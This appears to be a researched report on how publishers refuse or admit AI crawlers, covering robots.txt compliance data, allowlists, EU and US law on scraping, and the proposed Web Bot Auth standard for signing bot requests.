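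This is roughly the order we would expect from the earlier formula. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search optimization at the *Telegraph*, said that publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange", according to Press Gazette. But at an industry meeting covered by the trade publication Digiday, one publishing executive said a search team had noticed more visits from chatbots and asked the company not to block them.

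Licences explain many of the exceptions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. But a robots.txt file doesn't reliably show who has a deal. The Associated Press works with OpenAI but blocks its crawler GPTBot, and the Spanish newspaper *El País* blocks the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity, although the newspaper's owner has a partnership with that company. FT Strategies points out that a licensed company may receive articles through a private feed and not need to crawl.

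### The cost of serving crawlers

Like Read the Docs, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, pays heavily to serve crawlers. It reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI. Bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. Popular pages are cheap to serve because Wikimedia keeps copies of them in data centres close to readers. A crawler that goes through the entire site also requests many obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from the main data centres.

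Open-source projects have a similar problem, because their code sites can generate a separate page for every version of every file. In March 2025 GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, required each visitor's browser to solve a small computational puzzle before it could open the project's code site. Over about two and a half hours, roughly 3% of more than 80,000 requests passed, so most of the requests probably came from bots. Some of the failures may have been people with unusual browsers, and the puzzle doesn't distinguish AI companies' crawlers from other bots.

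The load varies widely from site to site. In November 2026, Known Agents, which sells bot-monitoring tools, estimated that bots had made about 34% of page views on more than 5,000 randomly chosen sites over 90 days (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). About 29% of those bots were related to AI. If they were as active as the other bots, they made roughly one in ten page views.

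### Artists who would refuse if they knew how

A site may admit AI crawlers even though its owner objects to them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they were likely to use it, though 77% doubted that AI companies would comply. The researchers recruited participants through artists' networks, and most had already taken some step to protect their work from AI. Artists in general may therefore be less worried about AI than those surveyed, and perhaps less familiar with robots.txt.

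Of 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file. Among 1,182 artists' websites checked in the same study, more than three quarters used one of eight hosting services, most of which don't let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offers a simple switch that disallows AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on.

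Web hosts and networks can change more robots.txt files with one setting than a campaign among site owners could. Carbonmade, a small portfolio host, disallowed GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler on all its customers' sites. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains were using a Cloudflare service that adds a refusal of AI training to their robots.txt files. These numbers partly reflect the decisions of the companies that design the settings, especially since Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in 2025.

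### From banned bots to admitted bots

A list of banned crawlers is never complete. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers name only a fraction of them. Some publishers have therefore begun to refuse every bot except those on a list. In robots.txt, such an allowlist can be very short:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
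Allow: /
```

This file admits two crawlers and refuses all others, including new ones that the publisher has never heard of.

The *Atlantic* adopted an allowlist in late 2025, and the magazine publisher People Inc. followed at the start of 2026. In June 2026, Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported that Reuters and *Time* had decided in May to do the same. *Time* admits about 70 bots, including some that keep its own website running. Reuters admits a bot if it comes with a licence, sends traffic, helps the site to function or helps it make money. Before the change, Reuters monitored bots for two years to work out which ones it could block without losing revenue. It says it saves almost enough on serving bots to pay the company that blocks them.

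Reuters uses robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay out, though it knows many bots ignore the file. Its executives hope the file will lead AI companies to ask for a licence, and they use it as a public benchmark for identifying unauthorized scraping. People Inc. blocks bots at the server. When it switched to this method, the number of bots it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. The switch also broke its email syndication for about five minutes, because the syndication relied on automated link checks.

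Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, also switched to an allowlist in May and now admits more than 60 bots. Allowlists are still rare. Deck cites a count by Known Agents in which about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default.

### Refusing training while admitting search

A more common approach is to block crawlers that collect training data and admit those that build search indexes. In the FT Strategies sample, 39 of the 70 publishers block GPTBot but only 16 block OAI-SearchBot, and 23 block GPTBot while giving OAI-SearchBot at least some access. All 70 let Googlebot into at least part of their site. Even among the startups, which rarely block any crawler, 15 block a training crawler while leaving every AI search crawler open, and none does the reverse.

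Sites on Cloudflare's network follow the same pattern. About 17% block AI training and fewer than 1% refuse search, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found Cloudflare's AI-blocking option switched on at only 5.7% of the popular sites they could test. The 17% and 5.7% figures cover different groups of sites, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them, but a large increase seems likely.

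Publishers who divide crawlers this way hope that AI search will send them readers, as ordinary search did. FT Strategies warns that the approach still leaves them exposed, because a chatbot can answer from an article published that morning even if no model was trained on it. Publishers also need separate rules for each company's crawlers and have to keep track of new crawler names. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, large AI companies promised publishers a single standard instruction that would replace some of these rules.

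## 2024 to 2026: whether crawlers obey refusals, and what the law adds

Most of these refusals are lines in robots.txt files, which have no means of enforcement. They can fail because a crawler ignores the file, because its operator says the file doesn't cover visits that a person requested, or because the AI system gets the same text from somewhere else. Blocking at the server can stop a crawler that identifies itself accurately, even if it doesn't follow robots.txt, but it can't stop an AI system from reading a copy on another site.

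### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt by building two small websites that disallowed them, one with a wildcard rule and the other with rules naming each crawler. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, OAI-SearchBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which puzzled the researchers because they hadn't asked ChatGPT to visit.

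In November 2024, the researchers asked AI assistants to fetch pages from the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products checked robots.txt and stayed out. But among the 5,000 most popular apps that other companies offered inside ChatGPT, the researchers found 23 separate crawlers, and most ignored the file. One obeyed robots.txt, one tried to read it but had a bug, one usually skipped it, and 20 never requested it. A publisher that used robots.txt to block every OpenAI crawler could therefore still have had its pages read inside ChatGPT.

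The good results come from well-known companies' crawlers on sites that contained nothing those companies badly wanted. The researchers also identified crawlers by their user-agent strings and internet addresses, so they would have missed any that hid their identity. Some AI traffic does pass for human browsing. In 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers this way.

### TollBit's counts

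TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests to working publishers' sites violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. By late 2025 the share was about 30%, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

The share of requests that violate robots.txt can rise even if no crawler changes its behaviour. Suppose a bot that never reads robots.txt makes 1,000 requests to each of 100 sites. If the number of sites that disallow it grows from five to 30, the share of its requests that are violations rises from 5% to 30%. Publishers were adding rules throughout this period, so the new rules probably explain part of the increase.

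TollBit found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. The 15% appears to be a share of fetchers, whereas the earlier figures are shares of requests, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved. Bytespider, Youbot and ChatGPT-User did worst, each fetching forbidden pages from almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named it. The Bytespider result agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw.

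TollBit also reports that crawlers ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* notes that only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the data were European, and that the gap may come from which publishers are TollBit's customers. Cloudflare and the security firm DataDome don't see the same regional gap in their data, though their figures measure the amount of bot traffic rather than whether bots obey sites' rules.

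TollBit sells a paywall for bots and Cloudflare sells blocking, so both gain customers when publishers stop trusting robots.txt. TollBit's definition of a violation also produces high numbers, because it includes any request to a disallowed address, regardless of what the bot's operator has said about its obligations. The counts can also be misleadingly low, because they exclude requests to sites that haven't disallowed the bot. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

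### Visits that a person requested

OpenAI used to say that ChatGPT-User complied with robots.txt. It removed that statement from its documentation on December 9, 2025, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). In March 2026, Google listed Google-Agent among its user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore robots.txt. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User also generally ignores it. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file, and in a 2025 TollBit experiment, Claude-User checked it before fetching a test page.

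The companies that claim an exception have a reasonable argument. People don't consult robots.txt before they open a page, and an agent that fetches one page for one person is more like a browser than a crawler copying a whole site. Liu and colleagues agree that the robots.txt standard doesn't clearly cover the case. But publishers admit browsers because they bring people who see the page, and an agent that returns only a summary may not.

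Many of the violations that TollBit attributes to ChatGPT-User in 2026 therefore reflect a dispute over what the file covers. The 42% figure is harder to excuse, because for most of late 2025 OpenAI still promised compliance in its documentation.

The change also affects what a publisher gains by refusing. OpenAI still says it honours a refusal of OAI-SearchBot. As Search Engine Journal notes, a site that disallows both that crawler and ChatGPT-User gives up its place in ChatGPT's search answers and may not stop ChatGPT-User from fetching its pages. To refuse ChatGPT-User reliably, a publisher has to block it at the server.

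### Other routes to the same text

A robots.txt file covers only the site that publishes it. If a newspaper licenses an article to a news portal, the portal's file determines which crawlers may read that copy. Old collections such as C4 also remain in circulation even if the original sites now block crawlers. According to PPC Land (2026), an investigation in November 2025 found that Common Crawl had supplied AI developers with millions of paywalled news articles despite publishers' objections.

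AI companies also keep copies of pages that their assistants have fetched. TollBit tested this with web pages displaying a code that changed every second, so the code in an assistant's answer showed when the page had been read. ChatGPT reused a copy for about 30 minutes, even for different users. Gemini kept one for about 15 minutes per user. Claude was still returning its first copy when the test ended after 16 days. All three cited the page as their source even when they answered from a stored copy. These results come from 2025 versions, but they show why a publisher's new refusal may take a while to affect answers.

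AI companies can also get publishers' text from search results, because Google shows an extract from each page it lists. SerpApi runs automated Google searches and sells the results to customers that include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). An AI system that answers from these extracts never contacts the publisher's server, so the publisher can't block it there or find it in the logs. Publishers could hide their pages from Google, but most depend on Google too much to do so, and competition authorities have begun to examine that dependence.

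### Whether refusing keeps a site out of AI answers

BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, published in March 2026, concludes that blocking makes little difference. The company, which sells public relations software, used 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products in response to 3,600 prompts. Of the leading news sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, 70.6% still appeared among the citations, as did 82.4% of those that disallowed OAI-SearchBot.

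These two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. As BuzzStream describes them, they cover citations in the whole dataset, which includes Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. None of the sites blocked Googlebot, which supplies those Google products. A newspaper that refused ChatGPT-User and then stopped appearing in ChatGPT would still count as cited if Gemini linked to it once.

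BuzzStream also reports that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations went to sites that disallow its retrieval bots. This figure avoids the problem with Google, but it rests on about 5,600 citations, far fewer than 4 million. That total is inferred from the 3,913 citations (69.7%) that went to sites disallowing ChatGPT-User, and it presumably covers citations of the news sites in the study.

The study doesn't report how often ChatGPT cited similar sites that let its bots in, so the 70% figure alone can't show whether refusing affects citations. If refusing had no effect and 80% of comparable news sites refused the bots, those sites would receive about 80% of the citations. A 70% share would then mean that refusing sites averaged only 58% as many citations as open ones, a large penalty. If only half of the sites refused, a 70% share would mean that refusing sites averaged more than twice as many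 citations as open ones, perhaps because they are better known.

The study's finding that 95% of the citations went to sites that disallow GPTBot is even weaker evidence. ChatGPT finds the pages it cites mainly by searching the web rather than from its training material, so there was little reason to expect that disallowing GPTBot would affect citations.

The data show that ChatGPT often cites sites whose robots.txt files disallow its retrieval bots, but they can't show how it got the material. BuzzStream considers the possibility that ChatGPT used copies made before the sites disallowed its bots, but only 15% of the cited publications existed before ChatGPT was released. Common Crawl may have supplied some pages, though about 70% of the sites disallowed its crawler too. Bots may also have ignored the rules, or ChatGPT may have relied on extracts from search results. Some publishers may have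 licensed their articles to OpenAI.

A citation doesn't show how much of an article the system read beyond the headline, and a count of citations leaves out answers that use a publisher's reporting without naming it. A much better test would track the same sites before and after they began refusing crawlers, and compare them with similar sites that never did.

### The European opt-out

European Union law gives a refusal some of the legal force that robots.txt lacks on its own. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the copyright owner has opted out by expressly reserving their rights. Text and data mining means automated analysis of text and data, and is generally taken to include AI training. For material on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of a suitable way to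 opt out. After a valid opt-out, a company needs permission to mine the work. Research organizations have a separate exception for scientific research, which an opt-out doesn't affect.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt when they collect training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

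The commitment also covers crawlers that someone else runs on a signatory's behalf, so a company can't avoid it by hiring a scraper. But it concerns data mining and training, and probably doesn't cover an agent that fetches a page to answer one person's question. It also does little to protect syndicated copies. If a crawler finds an article on a partner's site that has no opt-out, it has no obvious way of detecting that the owner opted out elsewhere.

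A sentence in a site's terms of service is less certain to count as an opt-out, since software may not recognize it. In its March 2026 guidance, the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, recommends thirteen opt-out techniques, including plain-language statements and blocking at the firewall (*AI preferences and opt-out signals*). Some publishers put the legal claim in robots.txt. Thunderbit, a company that sells a scraping tool, found 275 sites whose files cite the directive, most of them European news sites. Czech publishers also share a template that separates training crawlers from bots that retrieve pages for live answers.

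A site owner who disallows GPTBot in robots.txt gives OpenAI clear enough notice that they object to training. The file is much weaker evidence of an opt-out against a company whose crawler it doesn't mention.

### American courts treat robots.txt as a request

The United States has no equivalent opt-out, so publishers there have tried to apply older laws to robots.txt. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and Mashable, alleged that GPTBot had copied its sites against instructions in their robots.txt files. It claimed copyright infringement and also a violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids people to circumvent "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if a visitor ordinarily has to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get in.

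Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the DMCA claim on December 15, 2025, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. Ziff Davis then tried to add new allegations, including that OpenAI employees had found compliance a hindrance and that the company had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files. Three days later, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ruled that these allegations wouldn't save the claim even if they were true, because a robots.txt file keeps out only bots whose makers have chosen to obey it and so doesn't control access.

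The decision didn't settle whether OpenAI's copying infringed copyright. The legal scholar Goldman notes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the decision also leaves open whether ignoring the file can support a claim for trespass to chattels or a claim under the federal hacking law, which Amazon had already invoked against Perplexity's shopping agent. Goldman expects the ruling to help scrapers in such cases, because a judge has now written that robots.txt doesn't control access.

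### Scraping publishers through Google

Reddit's case concerns a barrier that can stop a bot. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to keep bots out. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard and that Perplexity uses the tool to find material for its answers. Perplexity replied that buying scraped data isn't circumvention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

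At the end of July 2026, Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, let most of the DMCA claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains his reasoning. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person may read. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents but not to others. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, since Reddit alleges that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran them.

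Reddit could sue even though its users own most of the posts, because the DMCA lets "any person injured" bring a claim. One injury Reddit alleged was a lost licence fee. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for its posts, but Perplexity has less reason to do so if it can get them through SerpApi. Indirect routes can thus lower the price a publisher gets for direct access, even if its own blocking works perfectly.

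Google has done worse in its own California suit against SerpApi, which concerns the same barrier. On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed every claim but let Google try to revive some of them (PPC Land, 2026, *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*). The DMCA protects barriers that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and most of the text in Google's results belongs to other people. Google had said it held licences but had not given enough detail about their terms. In August it dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the rest of the case on November 9 and gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint (Dobler, 2026, *Google scheitert erneut mit der DMCA-Klage gegen SerpApi*).

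Engelmayer distinguished the July ruling in Google's case because Reddit had described its agreement with Google, including restrictions on use and a duty to prevent unauthorized access. Most publishers appear in Google's results without such an agreement. If other courts make the same distinction, large platforms that can negotiate with Google will have a remedy against those who scrape its results, but small newspapers and bloggers may not.

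The two New York rulings also give publishers a reason to put up barriers instead of relying on requests. A bot check on a publisher's own site would seem to qualify more easily than SearchGuard did for Reddit, because the publisher installs it to protect its own work. But both are trial-court rulings, and Engelmayer decided only that Reddit's allegations would be enough if Reddit can prove them.

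### Terms of service

Publishers can also use contract law to enforce a refusal, and the rulings on search results don't exempt scrapers from it. hiQ lost to LinkedIn partly because it had broken a user agreement. But the operator of a crawler that reads public pages without an account usually hasn't agreed to any terms, and a link to them at the bottom of a page may not be enough to bind the operator.

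Publishers can't easily fill that gap by claiming unjust enrichment, meaning that an AI company profited unfairly from their work. Judges Stein and Engelmayer both dismissed such claims because federal copyright law overrides them. A publisher can make acceptance of its terms much easier to prove by requiring every reader to open an account, but this takes its pages off the open web.

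## 2025 to 2026: proving which agent is asking

A publisher that wants to admit some bots and refuse others, without making every reader log in, has to tell the bots apart. The allowlists at Reuters and *Time* work only if a program identifying itself as Googlebot really is Googlebot. Charging bots also requires knowing whose they are, because the publisher has to count a bot's fetches and referrals to use the earlier formula, and has to know whom to bill.

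BBC staff described this difficulty to internet engineers in July 2025. Needham and Craig (2025) wrote in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* that bots made about 23% of requests to the BBC's main website, despite its robots.txt rules. The BBC was serving bots between 10 million and 100 million pages a day, but it couldn't measure the total well because it couldn't identify the bots accurately. It also licenses its articles to other companies and wants to cut off a customer's access when a contract ends. To block one bot, staff had to work out its user-agent string, network addresses and purpose, mostly by hand, and then keep track as these changed.

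### Names, addresses and hostnames

User-agent strings cause trouble for honest operators as well as for sites that receive fake strings. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to send the browser's usual string for pages to display properly, even if its operator wants to identify the agent. Meunier and Major (2026) make this point in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the main technical proposal for replacing these methods.

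An internet address is harder to fake, because the server sends its reply there. Many operators therefore publish lists of the addresses their bots use. Lindahl (2025), who works at Common Crawl, argued on an engineers' mailing list that such lists are easy to get for many of the larger well-behaved bots, and attached data on 16 of them from nine operators, including Google, OpenAI and Apple. But DuckDuckGo's lists for its search crawler and its AI assistant were identical, so a publisher couldn't tell from the address alone which of the two was visiting.

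Google's hostname check is a reverse DNS lookup, and a careful site also confirms that the hostname leads back to the same address. This works for Googlebot because Google controls the records for its own addresses, but a bot on a rented server usually has a hostname that belongs to the cloud company.

Address lists are also less reliable for rented servers, and the BBC found that most bots run on the largest cloud companies' machines. Several customers may share an address, or one may take it over from another, so a site that blocks the address blocks all of them. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, adds that a well-behaved bot loses its reputation whenever it changes addresses. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

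None of these methods works for an agent that runs in a person's own browser. Its requests come from the person's home connection and carry the browser's ordinary user-agent string. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found six that use Chrome-like user-agent strings with home or local IP addresses.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets operators sign their bots' requests in a way nobody else can imitate. Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, announced the first drafts in May 2025. Meunier and Sandor Major of Google wrote the September 2026 version.

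The operator first creates a pair of keys, usually with a signature method called Ed25519. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a small file, called a directory, at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The operator doesn't have to contact any site beforehand or register with anyone.

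The bot then signs its requests under RFC 9421, a general standard for signing parts of web messages. Suppose a bot run from bot.example requests a match report at noon UTC on December 5, 2026. In this sample, the key's name and the signature are shortened, and the longest header runs over several lines:

```
GET /sport/final.html HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
User-Agent: ExampleBot/1.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://bot.example"
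Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1")
    ;created=1796472000;expires=1796472060
    ;keyid="poqk...8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:hT4x...Zw==:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the domain where the site can find the public key. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, which here is the type of request (GET), the site's hostname ("@authority"), the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header. The two times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, make this signature valid for one minute. The "keyid" identifies one key in the directory.

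To make the signature, the bot writes the covered parts in a fixed format and signs the resulting text with its private key. The text begins like this:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": news.example
"@path": /sport/final.html
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://bot.example"
```

A last line repeats the list of covered parts, the two times and the key's name, so nobody can alter those either.

When the request arrives, the site or its content delivery network gets the directory from bot.example, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the matching key. It rebuilds the text from the request and checks the signature against that text. The check fails if somebody has changed the path or the minute has passed. If the directory is unreachable, the site can't tell whether the signature is genuine, and Meunier and Major advise treating this as a third outcome, separate from success and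 failure.

A site also has to record which domain each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the site to store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming bot.example in the Signature-Agent header. The site would find the key among those it had stored, accept the signature and attribute the request to bot.example. The operator of bot.example couldn't detect this, because the site would never check that domain's directory.

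Anyone who obtains a copy of a signed request can send it again until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog. Cloudflare doesn't check nonces, which are one-time values that would let a site reject the second copy. Because the signature covers the hostname, a site that receives a signed request can't reuse it to impersonate the bot on other sites. But the draft doesn't require bots to cover the path, and a signature that covers only the hostname works for every page on the site.

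### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching bot.example's directory signed the request. Meunier and Major caution that it establishes "nothing about who operates the Agent". A publisher who knows that a domain belongs to OpenAI can conclude that OpenAI sent the request, unless someone stole the key. If the domain is unfamiliar, the publisher learns only that this is the same visitor as last time, but can use that to count, limit or refuse the visitor's fetches.

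The signature doesn't show why a bot is requesting a page. An operator can use separate keys for its search and training crawlers, as the draft recommends for bots an operator wants to keep distinct, but the publisher has to trust the operator about what each crawler does. A signature also doesn't show that the operator behaves well. A scraper can register a domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when sites start to block it. The protocol is meant to help sites recognize honest operators and does nothing to prevent this.

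It also doesn't identify the person who sent the agent. Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys, because sites could use them to track people.

A missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a person or a bot, since most requests from both are unsigned. The draft states that it gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. That may be hard to sustain if most well-known bots sign their requests, because a site that detects unsigned automated traffic will then have more reason to suspect it.

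### The standard is late, but some companies already sign

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, set up a working group on bot authentication in October 2025. *WG Action* (2025) includes crawlers, web archivers and agents that act for users in the group's scope. It excludes identifying those users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions, and assigning reputations to bots. The group was supposed to submit a specification for approval in April 2026 and operating advice in August.

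Less than two weeks later, at a meeting in Montréal, several engineers objected that the group had started on a solution before agreeing on the problem. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals, and one chair, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter (IETF, 2025). The group was still discussing use cases in April 2026, when the specification was due (IETF, 2026). Meunier and Major's proposal became an official working-group draft only on September 1. It has yet to go through final review, and its details may change.

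Some companies already sign their agents' requests. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, did so. In May 2026, Google published instructions for checking signatures on some of its own agents' requests (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Web Bot Auth*, 2026). Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the domain agent.bot.goog, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Search Engine Land reports that Google recommends sites also keep checking addresses, hostnames and user-agent strings. A publisher that admitted only signed bots today would therefore turn away many that it wants.

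### Cloudflare changes what "Verified" means

A publisher that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain still doesn't know whether to let the bot in. The IETF group left bots' reputations out of its work, so companies that protect websites supply that information instead. Cloudflare keeps a database of known bots, called BotBase, and labels some of them Verified.

To get Cloudflare's verified label, an operator has to show that its bot identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026) lists three accepted kinds of identification: a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses combined with a stable user-agent string, and reverse DNS. The bot must also obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable request rate and not evade site owners' preferences.

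Until July 2026, Cloudflare admitted Verified bots by default. Since then, the label has only made a bot eligible, and each site's settings for the bot's category, such as search or training, determine whether it gets in. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. A training crawler that identifies itself truthfully and passes every test can therefore still be blocked. A search crawler that fails the tests may be blocked even on sites that have chosen to admit search crawlers.

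Cloudflare's rules go beyond RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard. Cloudflare may remove an AI crawler that ignores "crawl-delay", a line sites use to ask crawlers to pause between requests, even though the standard doesn't define it. It also refuses the Verified label to bots that reproduce content in full. It isn't clear how strictly Cloudflare applies these rules. Its documentation lists Perplexity-User as an example in an older category of Verified bots, although Perplexity says this agent generally ignores robots.txt.

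### Naming the operator behind an intermediary

Companies increasingly request pages on behalf of someone else. A firm that rents out browsers in the cloud may run them for thousands of customers, but its signature identifies only the firm. Cloudflare now labels such services "Intermediary", and labels a bot "Direct" if a single operator controls it. Lee and Becker observe that a site owner might trust the payments company Stripe without trusting everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a hobby project.

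Cloudflare is experimenting with a way for the intermediary to name its customer, using Forwarded, an existing header that proxies use to pass on information that would otherwise be lost:

```
Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"
```

Here the intermediary acts for OpenAI, which promises to index the page, quote extracts and link back, and not to reproduce the page. A publisher that admits OpenAI could admit this request, whichever company's servers it came from.

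The header is plain text, so the site has to trust the intermediary to fill it in truthfully. The intermediary can include the header in its signature, but that would prove only who wrote it, not that it is accurate. Meunier and Major describe a stronger alternative in which the customer's agent and the rented browser each sign the request. The site can then check both signatures itself, but they don't prove that the browser was authorized to act on the customer's behalf. This alternative also requires every customer to manage keys, which the header does not.

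### The objection to gatekeepers

At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organization, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also argued that dishonest bots will keep disguising themselves and sites will keep trying to detect them, whether or not a standard exists. If so, the standard's main effect would be to give well-resourced companies a "fast lane".

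Alissa Cooper questioned whether sites care about identity at all, since they want to know how a bot will behave. Cooper said that commercial operators would be fine and that the group should worry about independent ones with good intentions and little money. Mark Nottingham saw benefits in identification but warned that reputations build up over time, which favours established bots. A new developer could publish a valid key and still be unknown to every site.

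Defenders of Web Bot Auth first reply that nobody controls who can have a key. An operator needs only a domain and some software, and a domain costs far less than a block of internet addresses. Small operators are most likely to rent servers, so they gain most from a reputation that follows them from one host to another. Meunier told the meeting that fair access for bots was one of the aims. The defenders' reply is a good answer to anyone who compares Web Bot Auth with the present system, in which sites already block by address and a bot blocked by mistake has little recourse. It is a weaker answer to Gillmor's price-checking bot, whose operator would rather it had no reputation.

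The second reply is that there can be many verifiers and many lists. According to Google, major bot-detection services, content delivery networks and firewalls already support the protocol, and a site can also check signatures itself. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format in which a bot's operator states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. A library association could use this format to publish a list of reputable archive crawlers, which would be available to any site.

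A site that can check every signature still has to decide whom to admit, and most small publishers will probably accept their provider's judgement. Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status across Cloudflare's whole network "a deterrent with teeth". Losing that status would hurt a developer whom Cloudflare removed by mistake just as much. A competing verifier could still recognize the developer's signature, but sites that rely on Cloudflare's list still wouldn't admit the developer's agent.

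The critics and Cloudflare also disagree about whose privacy is at stake. Cloudflare's *Control starts with transparency* argued in 2024 that people need privacy online, but that bots serve people and should be transparent to them. That distinction works well for a crawler that copies millions of pages but less well for an agent that looks up one person's medical symptoms, because whatever identifies the agent may also reveal something about its user. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need something more private.

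### A credential that doesn't name the bot

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for a bot to prove that it is in good standing without revealing which bot it is. They have in mind public-interest uses such as monitoring housing sites for discrimination. A site could easily stop such monitoring if it knew who was doing it.

A research group running such a bot would first register with an organization called an anchor, which checks that the group meets a published requirement, such as owning a domain or paying $100. The anchor then gives the bot a signed endorsement.

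On its first visit to a housing site, the bot sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid endorsement from this anchor and reveals nothing else. Showing the endorsement itself would identify the bot. The proof includes a number tied to the site's domain and the current time window, such as one day. If the bot asks the same site for a second credential that day, the number is the same and the site refuses. At another site the number is different, so the two sites can't tell by comparing numbers that they had the same visitor.

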